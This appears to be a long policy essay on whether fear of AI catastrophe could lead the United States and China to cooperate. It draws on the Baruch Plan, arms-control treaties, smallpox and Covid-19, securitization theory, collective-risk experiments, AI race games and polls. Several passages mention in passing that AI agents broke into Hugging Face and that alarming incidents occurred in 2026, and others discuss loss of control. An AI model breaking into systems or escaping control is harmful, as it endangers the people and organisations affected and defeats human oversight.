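A cartel works only if its suppliers cooperate. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* attributes the pace of nuclear spread partly to competition among suppliers, who find it harder to cooperate when several great powers compete. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says growing rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the system. An AI cartel would be even harder to enforce as long as companies publish capable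 models that anyone can download.

### Smallpox and Covid-19

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine over the following two decades, and from 1967 an American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Both superpowers had eliminated the disease at home but still had to guard against imported cases, so eradication benefited both without giving either a military advantage over the other. Even so, the Soviet military kept smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet weapons programme had stockpiled tons of it.

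The WHO estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, yet the pandemic made US-Chinese relations worse. Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement after a committee vote of 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions, including Russia's. China backed it, but the United States had already begun leaving the WHO and had quit the talks. Negotiators postponed the most contested part, a system for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens in return for some of the resulting vaccines and drugs, and states could not sign the agreement until that part was settled.

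### How a danger becomes a security matter

Whether leaders see a danger as humanity's problem or their own country's depends partly on how people present it. *Securitization theory*, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, holds that an issue becomes a security matter through persuasion. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, such as the state, and calls for emergency measures. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and governments can do things that voters or legislators would otherwise refuse. The danger may be real, but the theory explains why governments treat some deadly things as emergencies and others as routine. A missile that killed five people in a neighbouring country could start a war, while pollution from a power station that killed ten people there each year would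 probably lead to a diplomatic complaint.

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver used the word *macrosecuritization* for claims of this kind made on a scale above the state. Their examples included the Cold War, in which each side claimed to defend a whole way of life. In the narrower sense that matters for AI, a macrosecuritization succeeds when people accept that a danger threatens all humanity and calls for extraordinary joint measures. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how the People's Republic has placed itself within such claims about the Cold War, nuclear weapons and climate change, and how talk of humanity's security has affected China's domestic politics.

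Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, developed a theory of why states repeatedly fail to act against dangers to human survival. His dissertation abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the great powers are torn between seeing a technology as a threat to humanity, which requires joint restraint, and seeing it as a threat to the nation, which requires getting ahead. When the second view prevails, Sears wrote, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and joint action fails.

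Which story prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence the people telling each story have at home, and what leaders personally believe. This fits what happened in 1946, when the American nuclear monopoly was temporary, the scientists lost influence to Baruch and the military, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced that the bomb threatened everyone.

Sears studied three cases in detail: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. He also looked more briefly at the spread and prohibition of nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, and the loss of biodiversity. He thought the danger to humanity had at least partly outweighed national rivalry in four of these cases: the ozone hole, nuclear winter,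 biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The ban on biological weapons was only a partial success. In 1969 Nixon renounced American germ weapons, which had little military use for a country with nuclear arms. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them for all its members but provided no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

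*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. When they were invented, people disagreed about whether they endangered all humanity. By the time the danger was widely accepted, states had built armed forces, alliances and strategies around them, which made them hard to give up. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer while making the worst war far more destructive. The chance of disaster in any one year looks low, so each generation has reason to keep the benefit and pass most of the risk to later ones. AI could follow the same course if each more powerful system brings immediate profit and only a small additional chance of catastrophe.

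### What the theory leaves unsettled

It is hard to tell whether the national story causes rivalry or just accompanies it. Washington and Moscow were already quarrelling over Poland, Romania and Germany when the talks on atomic control began, and Stalin fully committed himself to building a bomb in August 1945, months before Baruch spoke. If leaders spoke of national danger because they already feared each other, persuading them to speak of danger to humanity instead would have changed little. Sears partly allowed for this by making the distribution of power one of his conditions, but the more the outcome depended on power, the less the stories explain it.

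His definition of failure adds to the difficulty, because an attempt fails if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. Great-power agreement is almost part of such a response by definition, so the finding that success coincides with agreement is less informative than it sounds. A better test would measure how leaders described a danger before anyone knew whether they would act on it.

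Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge success more strictly than Sears. They hold that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far, and they look for the cause in how people think about time, because a threat to humanity's existence implies that humanity's time could run out. Their explanation does not depend on great-power rivalry, so if it is right, ending the US-China rivalry would not be enough to make governments act.

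Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether security policy should aim to protect humanity as a whole, as Sears proposed in an earlier article. They argue that the word "humanity" can hide how unequally people contribute to global dangers and suffer from them. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. If governments take emergency powers against mere risks, there is no obvious point at which to stop. Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposals for worldwide surveillance and policing as an example of where this can lead. They worry most that the national security habit of dividing the world into friends and enemies will carry over into policy for all of humanity, and that powerful states will pass off their own interests as humanity's.

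The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to the worry that powerful states invoke shared dangers to serve their own interests. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons in the name of everyone's safety. Other states would be suspicious for the same reason if America or China proposed that only a few trusted powers should build advanced AI. But the treaty probably did make the world safer, so a bargain can serve powerful states' interests and still reduce a shared danger.

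In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that nuclear powers do not disarm, even though a nuclear war would destroy them too, because possessing the weapons has become part of how they see themselves and disarming would threaten that identity. Lewis-Jones also argues that protecting humanity will work only if states come to see it as a national interest. The record supports this second argument. Governments signed the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty for their own advantage, without first changing how they saw themselves as nations.

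### Four conditions compared

| Case | Source of the danger | Would the remedy shift relative power? | Could rivals check compliance? | Did a crisis come first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A rival's weapon and an arms race | Yes, greatly | Only through inspections that Stalin opposed | Yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Failed |
| Hotline, 1963 | Accident or misreading | No | Little to check | Yes, Cuba | Agreed and still in use |
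| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout, the arms race and new nuclear states | Little | Yes, from outside | Yes, Cuba | Agreed and largely kept |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | More states getting the bomb | Not between the superpowers | Mostly, through inspectors | Partly, Cuba and China's first test | Agreed, with some holdouts |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons of rivals and smaller states | Little, in Washington's view | No | No | Agreed, but the Soviet Union cheated |
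| Smallpox eradication, 1958–1980 | A virus | No | Yes, outbreaks were visible | No | Succeeded |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | A virus | Somewhat, through vaccines and technology | Weakly | Yes, Covid-19 | Adopted without the United States |

The clearest pattern is that the agreements rivals made and mostly kept left the balance of power between them about the same. The Baruch Plan, which would have ended the American nuclear monopoly and stopped the Soviet Union from getting its own bomb, failed. This is what the models of relative gains would predict.

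Cooperation has also tended to succeed where states could check compliance, but verification matters most when they can gain by cheating. The hotline needed no inspectors because neither superpower could gain much by misusing it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union saw enough value in germ weapons to break it. Negotiators of the test ban prohibited only the kinds of tests they could verify. This pattern fits Qi Haotian's prediction that states cooperate on dangers they can identify.

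Crises do not reliably lead rivals to cooperate. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not save plans for international control of atomic weapons, and Covid-19 produced only a limited agreement without the United States, whereas smallpox was eradicated without a sudden shock. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have helped because workable proposals that required little of either side had already been made. If the same holds for AI, an alarming incident is more likely to speed up a measure that officials have already drafted than to bring about a sweeping treaty.

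The source of a danger predicts cooperation less neatly than the common-threat view suggests. Rivals did cooperate against smallpox, nuclear fallout and accidental war. But a source that looks neutral can become a matter of blame, as the origin of Covid-19 did, and the Soviet Union took part in the campaign against smallpox while storing the virus as a weapon. AI could also become a matter of blame, because a loss of control at an American or Chinese laboratory would be easy to trace to one country.

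Judged by these four conditions, the AI channel that Washington and Beijing set up in 2026 resembles the hotline. A joint halt to developing superintelligence resembles the Baruch Plan, because it could freeze one country's lead and would be hard to verify. That resemblance would weaken if leaders came to believe that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it.

### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

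Seven cases are too few to separate four conditions that often occur together, and six of the seven cases come from a single rivalry. They are also among the best-known cases, and writers remember dramatic failures and signed treaties better than unfinished talks or dangers that nobody raised. Choosing the conditions after knowing the results risks the same hindsight bias that weakened Walt's study of alliances. The successes may also have been easy because little was at stake. If so, the four conditions describe which problems are easy and offer less help with hard ones.

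Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch episode a single observation, whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They suggest studying how people reasoned during it more than how it ended. They also list ways in which the nuclear comparison misleads. AI already has great economic value, so limits on the companies that develop it would cost more than limits on atomic research did in 1946. AI's accident risks are harder to see and probably harder to manage, and compliance would be harder to check. A state that can certainly strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but nobody can yet see a point at which more powerful AI would stop being useful.

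Some differences from 1946 may make cooperation on AI easier. The United States and the Soviet Union knew less about each other then than Washington and Beijing do now. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that AI was more open and international than atomic research had been, though the leading laboratories have since become more secretive about their best systems. But negotiators in 1946 had just lived through a world war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities, while those working on AI may have to agree before any comparable disaster.

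The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on loss of control. Truman and Stalin could each expect to control their own bombs and to frighten only their enemies with them. A government that doubted it could control its own AI would have reason to fear its own programme as well as its rival's, a problem Baruch and Gromyko did not have to negotiate over.

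## Experiments on groups that face a common danger

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments that vary a shared danger while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with historical cases. Most are about climate change or conflict between groups, and very few are about AI.

### Paying to prevent a loss

The German evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known design in 2008. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing all the money they had left, with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10% depending on the group.

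Each student's fair share of the target was €20. The table compares what a student could expect to keep if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Risk of losing savings if the group falls short | Expected savings if all pay a fair share | Expected savings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
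| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation rose with the danger, but the students were better off ignoring a 10% risk, and at 50% ignoring it made no difference on average. Paying clearly made sense only at 90%, and even then half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. A student does best by paying less than a fair share while the others make up the difference, and enough students tried this that their groups failed.

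The bottom row is a poor guide to how a government would react to a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. A student could lose at most €40, so a 10% risk meant an expected loss of at most €4.

Later versions brought the game closer to international politics. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% game and then gave players unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. The players did not share the effort fairly. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players could tell one another how they felt about the group's prospects. Groups did better with this communication, even when their members came from different cultures. It helped cooperative players keep paying after the group had fallen behind, but did not change how free riders behaved. Summits may likewise do more to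 keep willing governments committed than to persuade unwilling ones.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew that €120 was enough to avert the danger. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much money was needed, but that uncertainty about how much damage a disaster would do made no difference. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they measured how uncertain players had to be about the amount needed before cooperation collapsed.

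In one experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips for €0.10 each and ten expensive ones for €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was equally likely to be any value in a range centred on 150.

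An additional expensive chip costs a student €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the student, so it is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75. The break-even width is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate below that width and fail above it.

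| Chips needed | Groups that bought enough to be certain of safety | Students who bought at least as many as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The prediction held. The six groups that fell short in the 145-to-155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of escaping, while no group in the 140-to-160 condition had any chance. Honesty declined along with cooperation, since students who expected the group to fail had little reason to keep a promise. With the widest range, most of them bought either nothing or just the ten cheap chips.

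A chip in these experiments corresponds to a step of AI progress that a developer gives up, and the tipping point corresponds to the level of capability at which people could lose control. Nobody knows where that level is, or whether there is a single one, since it may depend on how good safety methods are at the time. Governments that all fear the same disaster could therefore still keep developing AI. Each step they give up is a definite loss, and if the danger could begin anywhere in a wide range, any one step is unlikely to decide whether the disaster happens.

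By the same arithmetic, the break-even width grows in proportion to the damage. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the width would have been about 158 chips, and cooperation should have been possible even with the widest range in the experiment. The 2014 experiment did not vary the damage, so this is only a prediction. If it is right, governments could cooperate without knowing exactly where the danger begins, provided they think the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with what they would give up at each step of restraint.

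In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning would help, in an experiment with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds of a game much like Milinski's, except that players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group fell short of the target. In one condition, players knew that the target was $120. In the others, they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to $84–156 or to $108–132.

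With a target of $120, 30% of the groups that never received a warning would have succeeded, compared with 40% of those given the vaguer warning, 70% of those given the more precise one and 90% of those that knew the target. With only ten groups in each condition, even the gap between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Still, only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning contributed $132, or $22 a player, which would have removed all risk.

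An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in is closer to the vaguer warning, because it shows that AI agents can do something alarming but gives little idea of how much more capable they would have to be before nobody could stop them. Tests that narrowed down that level of capability would be closer to the more precise warning, so the result gives Qi Haotian's hypothesis some experimental support. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people contribute more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when there is none, so a red line in an uncertain place is better than no red line.

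### Do rivals unite people more than nature does?

People who hope AI will unite rivals often have a common enemy in mind. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) recalls that in 1985 Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev was puzzled but said it would. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews research on the idea that cooperation increases when people face a common enemy, which can be an individual, a group or nature. One explanation is that a threat makes each person's effort more critical. Another is psychological and concerns how people behave as members of a group.

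A human enemy and a natural hazard may create different games. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* models defence against a natural threat as the sum of everyone's efforts, so each player is tempted to let others do the work, as in a prisoner's dilemma. An enemy can target the weakest point, so the defence is only as good as the smallest effort, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. But in a later model, in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016) found that an intelligent attacker changes defenders' behaviour only if it can see who has failed to defend and cannot commit itself to attacking at random.

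Loss of control over AI does not fit neatly into either category. No enemy chooses a target, but the least careful developer could cause the disaster however careful the others were, so the smallest effort may still decide the result. If so, states face a trust dilemma, which is better than a prisoner's dilemma. But careful states could not make themselves safe by cooperating only with one another. They could do that against a hazard where extra effort by some makes up for the neglect of others.

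Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, compared the two kinds of danger directly. They put 120 people from a Canadian university community into 40 groups of three for 20 rounds. In each round, the group faced a random risk of failure, and members could pay into a fund that increased the group's earnings and reduced the risk. Half the groups read that they were a business that might go bankrupt in an uncertain economy, and the other half read that rival businesses might outcompete them. Fewer than 6% of the words in the instructions differed, and the rules and payoffs were identical.

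Members who read about rivals contributed about seven percentage points more of their money. Most of the difference came when the risk was low. It shrank as the risk rose, and at the highest levels the source of the threat no longer mattered. This may explain why an earlier experiment by Jordan and colleagues found no difference between competition with another group and an impersonal target. Their participants faced a sharp, known threshold, and Barclay and Benard suggest that people facing near-certain failure will cooperate whatever the cause.

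For AI, this would mean that a rival has an advantage in uniting people while the danger seems remote, but loses it once disaster looks likely. However, the evidence is one experiment with a modest effect, and none of the participants had a real rival.

Before anyone saw the risk, each member could also secretly pay to raise or lower the figure shown to the group, without changing the real danger. They nearly always raised it. On average, the richest member of a group paid 1.50 laboratory dollars a round, which raised the apparent risk by 7.5 points and drew an extra 1.80 from the other two members combined. Richer members exaggerated more than poorer ones when the story was about rivals, but not when it was about the economy. Barclay and Benard's earlier paper, *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (2013), reported that people spent more on exaggeration when they held privileged positions that others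 could take from them.

A company seeking subsidies or a politician seeking re-election might gain in the same way from exaggerating the threat from a rival state's AI. But participants also exaggerated the impersonal threat, so the experiment gives no reason to trust warnings about loss of control more than warnings about China.

A more serious problem with applying this research to Washington and Beijing is that nearly all of it examines members of one group uniting against an outside enemy. Stronger cooperation against rivals than against nature is what one would expect in a bloc, with Americans and their allies drawing together because of China. For fear of AI to bring the United States and China together, two groups that already distrust each other would have to unite against something else.

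At a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif let two groups of boys compete until they were hostile, then set them tasks that needed everyone, such as restoring the camp's water supply. Hostility declined, though only after several such tasks. The boys could see within hours that working together had succeeded, and neither group had to worry that the other would use the water against it. AI powers working on a joint safety project would have neither advantage.

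### Experiments about AI

Few studies randomly vary whether people hear about AI as a race with China or as a shared danger. The main one is an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Respondents read a nationalist message, a message about the risks of an arms race with China, or a message that AI threatens all of humanity, while a control group read none of these. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

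Only the message about the arms race, which described the danger of the rivalry itself, had an effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment, by 27% according to the chapter, although GovAI's *Executive summary* calls the reduction slight. It did not increase support for cooperating with China. Neither the nationalist message nor the one about humanity, which came closest to describing a common threat, measurably changed preferences. A short paragraph is a weak treatment, and in 2018 most respondents had never used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

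*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a choice experiment from December 2025, in which respondents in seven countries chose between sets of AI rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety than innovation. The preference for international rules was stronger among respondents who generally believed in working with other countries, even at some cost to sovereignty. Fear of AI may therefore make people want stricter rules without making them want to share the rule-making with a rival. The experiment did not vary how risky AI appeared, so it cannot show that fear causes either preference.

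Newer attempts to test the framing itself are very small. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an online forum post, the experimenter asked 42 people from a LessWrong chat channel to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. With about 20 people in each group, all from a community preoccupied with AI risk, the result does little more than suggest a question for a proper study.

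*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied behaviour instead of opinions. Its 338 online participants played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. For a winner who had chosen it in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition.

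The researchers, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, had announced in advance that they expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices, but the rival's last move did. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would play unsafe next.

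The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this depended on what they had just done, and the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Most importantly, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show how people would race if one player's recklessness could ruin both.

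#### Simulation games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to transformative AI. Players usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research priorities without knowing the others' choices, and they may keep their own secret. A team can win, but all the teams can also lose together. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024.

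Teams typically formed blocs by nationality, with American companies siding with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down and work on safety, usually after governments had taken control of the companies or entered partnerships with them. Even so, trust was hard to build and deception was common. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate.

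The players were not a random sample. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is widespread. Such players might be expected to cooperate more readily than real officials, so their difficulty in doing so suggests that officials might struggle too. But the game was about a race, and people often compete in games for fun.

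The evidence from the games is also subjective. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the results of players' moves and summarised what happened. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. There was no comparison group that played without the danger of losing control. The games are most useful as a source of ideas. For example, the facilitators came to think that good outcomes often depend on an agreement that lets opposing states keep their autonomy and values. Rivals might therefore have to reassure each other that neither will dominate the other before they can deal with the danger they share.

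### From students to governments

The effect of uncertainty about where danger begins is probably the finding that carries over best from students to governments. A finance ministry could make the underlying calculation as easily as a student, and both the theory and two separate sets of experiments support the finding. The tendency to match a rival's last risky move should also carry over, because governments watch one another closely and have advisers whose job is to recommend a response. Leaders have more to gain than students from exaggerating a threat, because doing so can win them votes, budgets or obedience.

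The share of groups that avoid a disaster in these experiments does not carry over to states, because it depends on the sums of money, the number of players and the rules. In the climate games, players earned money only for themselves and gained nothing from another player's loss, so the games left out the concern about relative gains that realists emphasize. Everyone knew that the danger was real and how much they could lose, whereas governments disagree about both. The players were also strangers with no history of conflict.

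Governments are also organisations, and groups tend to compete with each other more than individuals do. Tim Wildschut and colleagues found this in a 2003 review that combined 130 comparisons. Some researchers have made the collective-risk game more like diplomacy by dividing 18 players into six small "countries" that elect representatives to a summit. But the students elected as representatives have no army, intelligence service or domestic opposition.

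Unlike the students in the threshold games, who could make promises but not enforce them, states can inspect, retaliate and make trade depend on compliance. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and used trade restrictions to deter countries from staying out. They argue that enforcement is needed when a tipping point is too uncertain to frighten players into cooperating. For AI, the obvious equivalent would be to deny advanced chips to countries that refuse to sign. That could hold an agreement together if both leading powers belonged to it. If one of them stayed out, the same restrictions would be hard to distinguish from balancing against a rival.

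## What publics, experts and governments say they fear

Experimenters choose what their participants will fear, so evidence of what people fear outside the laboratory has to come from polls, signed statements and speeches. These sources are flawed in different ways, since poll respondents face no consequences for their answers and presidents are usually trying to persuade someone.

### American opinion

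Most Americans see AI as a possible danger to everyone. In a Politico poll of September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults the same month, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control a priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

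Many Americans also worry about China leading in AI. In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 of them how concerned they would be, from 0 to 10, if China became the world leader. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% answered 6 or higher and 38% answered 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from attitudes to China in general. This fits alliance theory's suggestion that people judge an ambiguous technology by what they already think of its owner.

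A year later, fewer people seemed to care strongly about the United States leading in AI. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called it "extremely" or "very" important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). But another 34% chose "somewhat". Many people who answered 6 or 7 on RAND's scale might have chosen that too, so the two results may not differ much. Pew also found that 36% thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although American companies make the strongest models.

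Pollsters get less consistent answers when they set the two fears against each other. Politico's respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. When Change Research put a similar choice to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, however, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Wording probably explains part of the difference. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours oversight, reports that support for oversight ranges from 59% to 78% depending on how pollsters describe it.

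Both trade-off questions are about slowing down while China may not. In a trust dilemma, it is more useful to know whether people would hold back if China did too. Someone could easily oppose slowing down while China may not, but support it if China also held back. General attitudes to China are compatible with this. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) finds that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, support cooperation and engagement with China, though that question covered the whole relationship rather than AI specifically.

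Many people who fear AI are worried about people misusing it, rather than about a runaway system or China's lead. In a Quinnipiac poll, Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The people misusing it could be criminals or foreign governments. In a 2025 Gallup poll, described in Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would attack the United States with AI within 20 years.

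Fear of AI also has little influence on elections so far. The Argument (2026), an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A politician would lose few votes by ignoring fear of AI among the other 94%. The poll predates the incidents of July 2026, and the later polls do not show whether AI has since become a higher priority for voters.

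### Chinese opinion

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, provides the best available Chinese figures. The centre collected 2,000 valid online responses in July and September 2025, with quotas for age, sex, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated how threatening 17 dangers were to China, from 1 to 5, and the survey ranked the dangers by average score. Strategic competition with the United States ranked first at 3.60, and a technology blockade against China ranked third at 3.28. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields scored 3.05. Uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence ranked thirteenth at 2.86, behind climate change and organised crime but ahead of nuclear war.

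No pollster seems to have put the same questions about these fears to both publics, so the nearest pairs have to do.

| Fear | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | 72% rated their concern about a Chinese lead in AI at 6 or more out of 10 (RAND, spring 2025) | About 60% called strategic competition with the United States a high or very high threat (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2025) |
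| AI itself | 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | About 30% called uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence a high or very high threat (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2025) |

The table suggests that the Chinese public fears the rival much more than the technology, while Americans fear both. The second row exaggerates the gap, though. American pollsters asked their question a year later, after a summer of alarming incidents, and "concerned" is a weaker answer than "high threat". The Tsinghua researchers also asked about threats to China, so respondents who thought uncontrolled AI would harm everyone equally might not have ranked it high.

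In the same survey, 79% agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, while 15% agreed that it hoped to cooperate. But the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), based on 2,506 responses from late 2025, reports that the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat and still thinks China can potentially cooperate with it.

Outsiders cannot easily check Chinese polls, and respondents may hide what they think. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested for this with a survey method that conceals each respondent's opinion. Support for the Communist Party was between 50% and 70% with this method, compared with over 90% under direct questioning. The same caution could inflate answers that match the official line, such as the belief that the United States is trying to contain China. It is less clear how caution would skew answers about uncontrolled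 AI, since the government both promotes AI and warns about it.

Chinese attitudes to the United States also shift easily. In the Tsinghua study, some respondents read news reports before rating the United States out of 100. Those who read nothing gave it an average of 41, compared with 50 among those who read neutral reports and 35 among those who read negative ones. If a few articles can shift ratings this much, a poll taken during a trade war may be a poor guide to opinion after a friendly summit.

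### Opinion in other countries

In many other countries, people worry more about AI itself than about international competition over it. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalries (GZERO Media, 2026). Futurism reports that in 11 of the 15 countries, respondents thought China had overtaken the United States in AI.

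Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), covering 25 countries, reports that people were more often concerned than excited about AI and trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate it more than they trusted the United States or China. This helps to explain why, in the choice experiment described earlier, people in five other countries preferred international rules while Chinese and American respondents did not. Support for such rules is strongest in countries that do not build the leading systems and so would give up least by accepting them.

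### Researchers and security specialists

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers to date, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Researchers' views have probably changed since, because the systems that broke into Hugging Face did not exist then.

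Security specialists are closer to the people who make policy. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026, and 87% of them were serving or had served in the American government. Misuse by adversaries ranked first by a wide margin, with 72% naming it among their top three threats from advanced AI, compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to AI systems.

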